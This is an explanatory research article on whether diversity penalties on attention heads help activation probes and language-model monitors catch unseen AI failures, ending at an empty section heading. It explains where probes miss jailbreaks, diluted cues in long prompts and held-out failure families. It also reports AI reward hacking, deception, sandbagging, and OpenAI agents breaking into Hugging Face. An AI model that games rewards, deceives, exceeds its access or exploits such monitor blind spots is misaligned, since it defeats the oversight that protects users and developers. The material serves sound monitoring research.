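# Do diversity penalties on a detector's attention heads help it catch unseen AI failures?

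## What does an attention-based detector do, and what is an unseen failure?

A detector, or monitor, is a model that scores another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour or misuse. Many detectors contain several attention heads, which are parallel parts that each weight the words of a text differently. Researchers can add a diversity penalty to the training objective, which raises the loss when heads resemble one another. The idea is that if the heads differ, one of them may detect a kind of misbehaviour that was not in the training data.

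Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether diversity penalties on attention heads help a language-model monitor catch kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from ensembles of classifiers, attention heads trained for other tasks, and monitors that differ in other ways.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. One way to monitor an AI agent is to have a second language model review its actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice now. Another way is to use an activation probe, which takes less compute.

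### From tokens to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation. An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on these hidden states to predict a label such as "harmful". In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the hidden states of one layer near the middle of the model. The model computes these hidden states anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Using a second language model of similar ability to check the requests could double the cost.

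A probe must reduce a text's many tokens to a single number, so it needs a pooling rule. The simplest rule multiplies each token's hidden state by one learned vector and averages the results, but then ten incriminating tokens in a prompt of 100,000 barely change the average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests six rules, including the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and a weighted average whose weights the probe learns. A probe that learns these weights is called an attention probe. Early attention probes had one head, and later work added more.

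In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, each hidden state first goes through a small neural network that all the heads share. Call the result for token $j$ the vector $y_j$. Each head $h$ then has two learned vectors of its own, a query $q_h$ and a value $v_h$, and does the following:

1. It multiplies the query by each token's vector, which gives every token a relevance score, $q_h^\top y_j$.
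2. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The weights are positive and sum to one.
3. It multiplies the value vector by each token's vector, which gives the token's contribution, $v_h^\top y_j$. This can be positive or negative.
4. It averages the contributions using the attention weights.

The probe adds up the heads' outputs. With the attention weights written out separately, the formula in Kramár and colleagues is

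$$f(S)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j}\,(v_h^\top y_j),\qquad a_{h,j}=\frac{\exp(q_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q_h^\top y_k)}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $n$ the number of tokens. The probe then adds a learned constant $b$ and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. If $\sigma(f(S)+b)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the detector flags the text.

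For example, suppose the instruction is "delete logs quietly", each word is a token, and $y_j$ has only two coordinates, the first measuring destruction and the second secrecy. Real vectors have far more coordinates, and they aren't labeled. Head 1 has query (1, 0) and value (1, 0). Head 2 has query (0, 1) and value (0, 2).

| Token | Vector | Head 1 weight | Head 1 contribution | Head 2 weight | Head 2 contribution |
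|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | (2, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 0.212 | 0 |
| logs | (1, 0) | 0.245 | 1 | 0.212 | 0 |
| quietly | (0, 1) | 0.090 | 0 | 0.576 | 2 |

Head 1 gives 0.665 × 2 + 0.245 × 1 = 1.575, and head 2 gives 0.576 × 2 = 1.152. The sum is 2.727. Adding $b = -2$ gives 0.727, whose sigmoid is about 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the instruction. The query determines how much weight each token gets, while the value determines the number that weight multiplies.

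A language model fine-tuned to act as a monitor also has attention heads, often hundreds of them spread over many layers. Each head passes a vector to later layers, and only the final step produces a score, so heads don't each add a separate term to the total as they do in the probe. The concern that heads trained on the same labels will converge on the same cue applies to a fine-tuned monitor as much as to a probe. If developers only prompt an existing model to act as a monitor, a diversity penalty can't be applied because there is no training.

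### Where probes are in use

AI companies now use probes outside research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system the company uses to monitor its internal traffic. Activation probes are "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

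In the two-stage cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, a probe is the first layer. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold passes as harmless, one that scores above an upper threshold counts as an attack, and only those in between go to a language model for a second check. A harmful prompt with a confidently low probe score never reaches the language model, so it matters a good deal which prompts all of the probe's heads miss.

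### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with averages

A detector has two error rates at a given threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR.

To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that scores 2 per cent of benign cases above every harmful case, and the other 98 per cent below every harmful case, has an AUROC of 0.98. At an FPR of 1 per cent it catches nothing, because the threshold has to sit within that top 2 per cent, above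 every harmful case. A detector that scores 80 per cent of harmful cases above every benign one, and ranks the rest at chance, has an AUROC of only 0.90 but catches just over 80 per cent of harmful cases at the same FPR.

Low false positive rates matter because almost all traffic is benign. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of those transcripts were harmful, a detector that caught 90 per cent of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would raise about 43,000 correct flags and 4.8 million false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about one in twelve would be.

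Kramár and colleagues account for this asymmetry by setting the threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks 2, since an occasional mistake on those questions is tolerable.

A diversity penalty should therefore be judged by its effect on coverage, which is the set of failures that a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate. If the detector catches more failures only because it now flags more of everything, lowering its threshold would have had the same effect.

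### New examples, new formats, new families

"Generalises to unseen data" can mean at least three things, and people run them together all the time.

The easiest test uses new examples of a failure the detector was trained on. For example, a detector trained on requests for help with breaking into a database is tested on similar requests collected in the same way. Nearly every machine-learning experiment includes a test like this, and a detector can pass it by learning little more than the dataset's vocabulary.

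A harder test is to keep the same failure but change its format. Kramár and colleagues buried short harmful requests in long prompts full of code, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last code repository. The benign prompts of this type averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the ordinary training data contained no long prompts. They also tested disguised attacks. Some were altered by known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and others were rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro as parts of a story. Conversations in which a user escalates over several turns are a less clean test of unseen formats, because the training data included some, though the validation data used to set the threshold did not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that earlier research found language models themselves do poorly on long inputs and multi-turn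 conversations, so it is not very surprising that probes on their hidden states do too.

The hardest test holds out a failure family, meaning one whole kind of misbehaviour. For example, one might train a detector on sabotage and on misuse for cyberattacks, then test it on an agent that deceives its user about its goal. From here on, "unseen failure" means a case from a family that was absent from both the training data and the data used for tuning. The main experiments of Kramár and colleagues contain no such case, since every attack in them is cyber misuse. Goodfire's probes detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire announced that these probes generalise well beyond their training data, but success on unfamiliar reward hacking doesn't show that they can detect an unfamiliar family of failures.

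A detector can fail the two harder tests for different reasons. When a known attack sits inside a million tokens of code, the cue is still in the text but diluted, and a better pooling rule may recover it. When the failure is of a new family, the cue may be absent. Diversity among heads is mainly meant to help with new families, so success on long prompts would be weak evidence for it.

The boundaries between families of failures are a matter of judgment. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goodfire describes the break-in as reconnaissance for cheating on an evaluation, which makes it both reward hacking and a cyberattack. Before running a test, an experimenter has to decide whether such a case counts as unseen for a detector trained only on cyber misuse, and the result may depend on that decision.

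Laboratory tests can also hold out only the failure families that somebody has already thought of. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures inevitably emerge only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A held-out family is a somewhat imperfect substitute for those failures.

### The hypothesis

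Heads can end up alike because the training loss depends on them only through their sum. Kramár and colleagues train their probes to minimise cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the label. For a text with label $\ell$ (1 for harmful, 0 for benign), the slope of the loss with respect to any head's output is $\sigma(f(S)+b)-\ell$, which is the same for every head. All the heads therefore receive the same correction, and they differ mainly because of their random starting points. If one cue is enough to sort the training data, the correction shrinks towards zero once the heads have found it, leaving little pressure to learn a second.

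The hypothesis is that heads trained this way may all rely on the same cue, so they would all miss a failure that lacks it. Under this hypothesis, penalizing similarity between the heads would lead at least one of them to use another cue that the failure does have.

The toy detector shows how this could work. If we replace head 2 with a copy of head 1, both heads respond to destruction. The modified detector flags "delete logs quietly" with a score of 0.76, higher than before. But "send weights secretly", with the vectors (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), involves no destruction, so both heads output zero and the score is only 0.12. The original detector, whose second head responds to secrecy, flags the same text with a score of 0.76.

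But a harmless request, "run backup silently", could have exactly the same three vectors. The original detector would also score it at 0.76 and raise a false alarm. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.76 to remove the false alarm, the detector loses the new catch and also misses "delete logs quietly", which scored only 0.67. The twin-headed detector, at its old threshold, still catches "delete logs quietly" and does not flag the backup request. Whether different heads widen coverage therefore depends on how well the additional cue separates harmful from benign cases.

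The hypothesis also depends on the training data. If the data already contain failures without the dominant cue, the correction on those cases stays large and the heads may specialise without a penalty. If nothing in the data connects secrecy with harm, a penalty can push head 2 away from destruction but does not steer it towards secrecy rather than sentence length or punctuation. The heads of an attention probe also share one layer's hidden states and, in this design, one small network in front of them, so pushing the heads apart cannot recover information that the shared part has discarded.

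## What does a diversity penalty ask the heads to do?

Training with a diversity penalty $P$ minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy, and the strength $\lambda$ determines how much fit to the training data the optimiser gives up to make the heads differ. Researchers have computed $P$ from the heads' attention weights, from their outputs, from their learned projection weights, and from the gradients of the score with respect to the input. Two heads can be far apart on one of these and identical on another, so the choice matters.

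### Attention weights

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, trained text classifiers with 30 heads for tasks such as guessing the age group of a tweet's author. Put the attention weights in a matrix $A$, with one row per head and one column per token. Their penalty is

$$P=\|AA^\top-I\|_F^2=\sum_h (1-a_h\cdot a_h)^2+\sum_{h\neq k}(a_h\cdot a_k)^2$$

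where $I$ is the identity matrix, $a_h$ is head $h$'s row of weights, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The product $a_h\cdot a_k$ is the overlap of two heads: multiply their weights token by token and add the results.

If two heads both put weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on four tokens, each head's overlap with itself and with the other head is 0.52. The penalty is 2 × 0.48² + 2 × 0.52², or about 1.00. Changing the second head's weights to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) cuts the overlap between the heads to 0.16 and the penalty to about 0.51. If each head puts all its weight on a different token, the penalty is 0.

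The diagonal terms $(1-a_h\cdot a_h)^2$, which compare each head only with itself, contribute 0.46 of that 0.51. They shrink as a head concentrates on a single token. Lin and colleagues intended this, since they wanted each head to focus on as few words as possible, but it means the penalty can fall without the heads becoming more diverse. If two heads that are spread evenly over the four tokens both sharpen to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the penalty falls from 1.25 to 1.00, yet the heads are still identical. So if a classifier improves under this penalty, the cause may be sharper attention rather than greater diversity.

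Lin and colleagues first tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training was unstable, perhaps because maximising the divergence drives many weights to zero. Maximising it also did not make the heads concentrate.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, worked on machine translation. Their term for attended positions is

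$$D_{\text{position}}=-\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\langle A^i,A^j\rangle$$

where $A^i$ holds head $i$'s attention weights and $\langle A^i,A^j\rangle$ is again the overlap. Training maximises $D$, so it works as a penalty with the sign reversed. The double sum includes each head paired with itself, and here self-overlap counts against the head. The term therefore rewards spreading out, the opposite of what the diagonal in Lin and colleagues does. In a probe, where each head has one set of weights per text, the double sum equals the squared length of $\sum_h a_h$. This is smallest when the heads together cover all the tokens evenly, and two identical, evenly spread heads manage that perfectly well.

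It is possible to leave the diagonal out. Wen, Shao and Lei (2026), in *CARE*, an image classifier for tasks such as telling bird species apart, penalised the average cosine similarity between different heads' attention maps:

$$P=\frac{1}{H(H-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|a_j\|}$$

A separate term lowers the entropy of the strongest heads, so concentration has its own strength. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, used squared distances instead, with a threshold $m$ beyond which more difference earns nothing:

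$$P=\sum_{i<j}\max\left(m-\|A^i-A^j\|_F^2,\;0\right)$$

They set $m$ to 1. Their heads have a separate attention weight for every coordinate of a hidden state, but the formula also works for ordinary weights. The table gives the values of all four formulas for pairs of heads over four tokens, where lower values count as more diverse.

| Weights of the two heads | Lin and colleagues | Li and colleagues, sign reversed | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
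|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) twice | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) twice | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The differences grow with text length. Two identical heads spread evenly over 1,000 tokens have an overlap of only 0.001. The penalty in Lin and colleagues is then about 2, almost all from the diagonal, so it pushes each head to concentrate on fewer tokens but barely pushes the heads apart. The distance in Chen and colleagues is close to zero both for these heads and for two heads that cover separate halves of the text. Only the cosine, which is 1 for the identical heads and 0 for the separate ones, distinguishes the two cases. This matters for misuse probes,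 which may have to read prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

All these penalties depend only on the weights a head gives the tokens, not on what it computes from them. In the toy detector of the previous section, one head responds only to destruction and the other only to secrecy. The formula in Lin and colleagues still gives them a penalty of 0.69 on "delete logs quietly", because both heads put some weight on every word.

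### Outputs and value subspaces

Li and colleagues also tested two terms that use what the heads read. A translation model's head multiplies each token's hidden state by a matrix to get a value vector, then averages these vectors using its attention weights. The subspace term compares the value vectors $V^i$ before averaging, and the output term compares the averages $O^i$:

$$D_{\text{subspace}}=-\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{V^i\cdot V^j}{\|V^i\|\,\|V^j\|},\qquad D_{\text{output}}=-\frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{O^i\cdot O^j}{\|O^i\|\,\|O^j\|}$$

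These terms cannot replace the one on positions. Li and colleagues report each score as $e^{D}$, which has a maximum of 1. Training with the output term raised the output score from 0.881 to 0.997 but barely changed the position score, which went from 0.007 to 0.006.

The formula suggests that a score of 0.997 means the heads' outputs partly opposed one another, though Li and colleagues take it to mean that they were almost perpendicular. Their model had eight heads. If all eight outputs are perpendicular, only the eight self-comparisons remain in the sum, so $D=-1/8$ and $e^D=0.88$, the model's score *without* any penalty. A score of 0.997 requires an average cosine of about −0.14 between different heads, so the outputs, scaled to equal length, nearly cancel when added. A translation model can tolerate this because a later matrix recombines the outputs, but an attention probe only adds them,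 so opposed outputs would cancel. Squaring the cosines stops the penalty from rewarding opposed outputs, since a squared cosine is smallest when the vectors are perpendicular.

A cosine penalty also doesn't work on the outputs of the probe's heads, because each head outputs a single number and the cosine of two numbers is always 1 or −1. A developer could instead compare the heads' averaged hidden states before multiplying them by the value vector, much like a version of Chen and colleagues' penalty that uses distances between output vectors. They could also compare the heads' scores across a batch of texts, which is close to negative correlation learning, an older method for training ensembles.

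### Projection weights

A penalty on projection weights has already turned up in a misuse probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a search by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes programs and improves them using their test scores. The best probe it designed has this term in its loss:

$$P=\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$$

Here $W$ is the matrix that projects hidden states to the heads' values. If each column of $W$ belongs to one head, the off-diagonal entries are dot products between heads, and the diagonal terms push each column towards length 1. This probe takes the maximum and minimum over tokens instead of an attention-weighted average, so it has no attention weights to penalise.

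Chen and colleagues also tried their distance penalty on weights, using the first matrix that computes each head's attention. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (2026) defines a Head Diversity Index from the key projections, the matrices that prepare tokens for comparison with a head's query. The index is 1 when every pair of heads projects onto perpendicular subspaces and 0 when all the matrices are identical.

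Such measures take little compute because they need no text, but for the same reason they ignore which hidden states actually occur. Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that the second is zero for every token in the training data. The value vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet they give every training token the same contribution. The second coordinate may well be non-zero in some unseen failure, but if the two heads have the same query, together they do no more than a single head with the value vector (2, 0), which ignores that coordinate.

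### Input gradients

The remaining kind of penalty compares how the score would respond to small changes in the input. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, applied it to image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. For each head, they take the gradient of the top predicted score with respect to the attention layer's input, letting it flow back through that head alone. This yields one vector per token and head. The penalty is

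$$P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2\left(g_{i,n},\,g_{j,n}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens, $g_{i,n}$ is the gradient for head $i$ at token $n$, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two such gradients.

For an attention probe, the gradient has a simple form. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, then

$$\frac{\partial o_h}{\partial y_j}=a_{h,j}\left[v_h+(v_h^\top y_j-o_h)\,q_h\right]$$

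The attention weight $a_{h,j}$ only scales this vector, so it doesn't affect the cosine. The penalty therefore compares the features two heads respond to at a token, regardless of how much weight each head puts on that token. For the toy detector, the penalty is exactly 0 because one head's gradient always lies along the destruction coordinate and the other's along the secrecy coordinate. Of the penalties here, this one probably comes closest to measuring whether heads use different evidence.

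But it can also fail. If two heads weight all tokens evenly, the value vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) again produce perpendicular gradients and identical scores on the training data. Nicolicioiu and colleagues mention that earlier work on gradient penalties ran into "adversarial" solutions. They hoped the built-in tendencies of vision transformers would avoid these solutions, but a small probe has much less built-in structure to help avoid them.

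### How strong should the penalty be?

Published penalty strengths can't be compared directly, because the penalties are on different scales. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.0 for terms that average over pairs of heads. Wen and colleagues used 0.05 for diversity and 0.01 for concentration. Lin and colleagues used 1.0 on two tasks and 0.3 on a third, but their penalty is a sum over 900 entries. If 30 heads start with their attention spread evenly over a 20-token tweet, that sum is about 29, and 27 of it comes from the diagonal. Random guessing among five age groups gives a cross-entropy of only 1.6, so early training would probably mostly concentrate the attention. The penalty also could never reach zero, because 30 heads can't each attend to a different token when there are only 20.

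If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the penalty makes the heads differ even when that means losing useful cues. Even modest-looking values can be too large. Accuracy fell when the regularisers of Wen and colleagues were used alone, and it also fell with a cosine penalty of strength 0.1 in *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* (2026).

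Developers usually pick the penalty strength that works best on validation data. Chen and colleagues tried five values this way, from 1 down to 0.0001. This method is less suited to a detector of unseen failures. When validation data resemble the training data, learning a second cue improves the validation score little, so the chosen penalty may be too weak to matter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues chose their settings on labelled images from the shifted distribution they wanted to handle, but nobody has labelled examples of a truly unseen failure family.

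The penalty's strength can also differ between pairs of heads. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) argues against pushing hardest on heads that strongly affect each other's training, because heads that interact are not necessarily redundant. In its experiments, this weighting pushed apart heads that tracked subjects and heads that tracked objects, and performance fell on tasks that needed both.

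### Different heads, same detector

A more basic problem is that training can lower a penalty on attention weights without changing what the probe detects. Suppose two heads have the same query $q$ and the same value vector $v$. If the first head's value vector becomes $2v$ and the second's becomes zero, the sum of the heads, and so the probe's score, stays the same for every text. The second head's query no longer affects the score, so the optimiser can point it at any token, such as a full stop. In the four-token example, changing the second head's attention weights to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) cuts the penalty from 1.00 to 0.51, but the probe still catches and misses the same cases, including unseen failures.

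Training can reach this state gradually. As the penalty moves a head's attention towards an uninformative token, the head's output becomes less useful, and reducing the task loss can then mean shrinking the head's value vector and relying more on the other head. Once the value vector is close to zero, the task loss has almost no effect on the query, and the penalty alone determines where the head attends. The value vector grows back only if the new tokens help classify the training data.

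Weight decay, which penalises large weights, discourages this slightly, because the squared length of $2v$ is twice the combined squared lengths of the two original vectors. AlphaEvolve's probe uses an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values and does not discourage this at all.

Other diversity penalties also allow a head to contribute little or nothing. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the outputs, so a tiny output in a new direction counts as fully different. A distance penalty on outputs is satisfied when one head outputs zero and the other outputs something large. The diagonal terms of $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ stop a projection from shrinking, but AlphaEvolve's probe also has learned gates and output weights, and either can switch a head off.

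### Safeguards

Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026), in *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, built two safeguards into a model trained on radio signals. They first subtract from each head's attention weights their mean over the sequence. The products of these centred weights form a matrix $S$, whose off-diagonal entries $S_{\text{off}}$ measure how two heads' weights vary together and whose diagonal $D$ measures how much each head's own weights vary. The loss is

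$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}=\mathbb{E}\left[|S_{\text{off}}|\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{D+\epsilon}\right)\right]$$

with $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. On its own, the first term has a trivial solution: if every head spreads its weight evenly, all the centred weights are zero and so is the term. The second term is a variance floor that penalises such flat heads. In practice it acts much like the diagonal in Lin and colleagues. Over four tokens, even a head with all its weight on one token reaches only 0.87, still short of the floor of 1, so the term keeps pushing towards concentration.

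The other safeguard deals with collapsing projections. Botero and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty can drive queries and keys towards zero, which makes the attention uniform. They pass every entry $x$ of the query and key projections through a function they call SoftAbsFloor:

$$x+\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\epsilon\,\sigma(-|x|/\epsilon)$$

The function leaves large entries almost unchanged and keeps small ones at least 0.00005 away from zero. Entries that small still produce nearly uniform attention, so the function probably helps mainly by keeping the projections away from the point where queries and keys are both zero and neither receives a gradient.

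Botero and colleagues apply no safeguard to the value projection, reasoning that it plays no part in computing attention. That is reasonable for the collapse they had in mind, but a silent head can have sharply focused attention, normal queries and keys, and a value vector of zero. Neither safeguard would prevent this. A detector would need a further requirement, such as a minimum on how much each head's contribution to the score varies between texts. Even then, two heads could meet the minimum with contributions that cancel when the probe adds them up.

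## Does attending to different tokens mean using different evidence?

A penalty can also leave a detector unchanged when every head affects the score. Even if the penalty has moved the heads onto different tokens, they may still depend on the same evidence, meaning the information in the activations that changes a head's contribution to the score.

### One cue, many tokens

In the toy detector, the vector for "quietly" was (0, 1), with no destruction component. In a real language model, the layers below the probe pass information between tokens, so "quietly" could pick up a copy of the destruction feature from "delete" and become (2, 1). If two heads share the value vector (1, 0), but one attends only to "delete" and the other only to "quietly", both output 2. The penalty in Lin and colleagues is then 0, its minimum, although both heads use the same destruction feature. If both heads instead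 attend only to "quietly", with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), one measures destruction and the other secrecy, but the penalty is 2, the maximum for two heads.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of copying in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They calculated how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token, and expressed each result as a share of the total. The median share for a hidden state's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent at layer 6 and 10.7 per cent at layer 12. In the last two layers, 30 per cent of hidden states were more sensitive to some other token than to their own. Yet a linear map could still recover 93 per cent of the original tokens from the last layer. A hidden state can therefore identify its own token while also carrying a good deal of information from the surrounding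 text.

Tokens in BERT mixed mostly with nearby tokens, the nearest contributing most, and the texts averaged only 58 tokens. In a transcript of 100,000 tokens, a cue may well spread through its own paragraph and not much further. BERT tokens also draw on text both before and after them. In the models behind today's chatbots and agents, information only flows forward, so a cue can reach only the tokens after it, and there are few of those if it appears near the end.

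A probe can score the same word differently depending on context. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) placed words such as "knife" and "weapon" in neutral, harmful and positive sentences, and their harmfulness scores changed with the sentence. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the tokens of two texts that differed only in whether the system prompt set a deceptive or an honest persona. Any difference between the scores of matching tokens must come from the persona. Two heads attending to different words of such a text could therefore both be detecting the persona.

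Position can still matter a lot. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that hidden states only weakly predicted whether a model would refuse a request over most of the prompt, with a spike near its end. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found the reverse in jailbreaks, where a probe that detected the harmful request at earlier tokens often missed it at the last one. Among the jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed, 87 for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo 3 contained a harmful request that could be located in the prompt. A second head on earlier tokens might catch some of these, but taking the highest score over all positions flagged every jailbreak and also every prompt in XSTest, a set used to measure false alarms.

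Learned weighting also improves accuracy. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes on one safety dataset and tested them on another, ToxicChat. Fixed pooling scored 53 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Learned attention weights raised the score to 65, and a larger probe with multi-head self-attention reached 73. But the number of trainable parameters also grew, from about 3,000 to 35 million, so we can't credit the whole gain to how the probes weighted tokens.

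How much the attention weights matter depends on how similar the hidden states are. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text was 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. With hidden states this similar, shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output. They then added a penalty on the similarity of the hidden states. After that, shuffling had a large effect, and the share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent, while accuracy mostly stayed close to the original.

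That penalty acts on the hidden states, not on the weights. An activation probe cannot use it directly because the hidden states belong to a frozen model, but a developer could apply it to the small network that the heads share. This would make attending to different tokens matter more, but it would not ensure that the tokens contain different evidence about harm.

### Perpendicular directions

A penalty on value vectors avoids the problem of copied cues by comparing what the heads read, regardless of which tokens they attend to. If the value vectors are orthogonal (perpendicular), each head responds to a different direction in activation space. But a model can encode one distinction along many orthogonal directions, so the heads may still use the same evidence.

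Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, looked for such directions in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, two of them DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and told it to argue persuasively for a given answer. Arguments for wrong answers counted as deceptive. From the hidden state of the final token, Boxo and colleagues then ran a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

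1. Train a linear classifier to tell deceptive from honest arguments. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Remove from every activation $h$ its component along $w$, leaving $h-\frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all those already removed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests the same method on deception, writes the activation after $k$ rounds as $h_k=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}P_{N(w_i)}\right)h$, where each $P_{N(w_i)}$ removes one direction.

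Boxo and colleagues found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in both Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, the classifiers started near chance, so there was little to remove. In the larger models, a developer could give dozens of heads mutually perpendicular value vectors, and each head could still detect this one kind of deception on its own. A penalty on overlap between the vectors would then be zero, even though the heads might detect nothing else.

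The counts don't show that there are a hundred separate signs of deception, though. Boxo and colleagues used logistic regression, which can beat guessing on its training data only if the average activations of the two classes differ. Two averages differ along a single direction, so deleting that direction would remove all the linear evidence in the training data in one step. The procedure takes many rounds because the classifiers learn other directions. They give more weight to coordinates with little noise, and with limited data they also fit chance patterns.

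For example, suppose deceptive texts average (1, 1) and honest ones (0, 0), and the second coordinate is noisier. The first classifier relies mainly on the first coordinate. Removing that classifier's direction leaves most of the second coordinate for the next classifier to use. But both coordinates may register the same cue, such as strained wording. In that case, two heads with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both miss deceptive texts that lack that cue.

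Boxo and colleagues studied only one form of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models may represent different forms differently. Perpendicular heads could then be useful, provided they landed on the right directions. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested how much the choice of directions matters. They trained probes on deception in role-play and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They broke the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them, and kept the first 100.

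A probe trained on role-play data using the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the same data but restricted to about 15 well-chosen components reached 0.929 and 0.832. Yoo and Skapars chose these components using labelled examples of the new deception, so a developer could not expect the same scores on an unseen failure. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

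This is the most encouraging result here for diversity penalties, since it means a probe can rely on the wrong directions when the same activations contain better ones. But all 100 components are orthogonal to one another, whether useful or not, so orthogonality can't be used to pick out the useful ones. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model pick components from descriptions of what they encoded, without using the new data, AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

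### The dispute over attention as explanation

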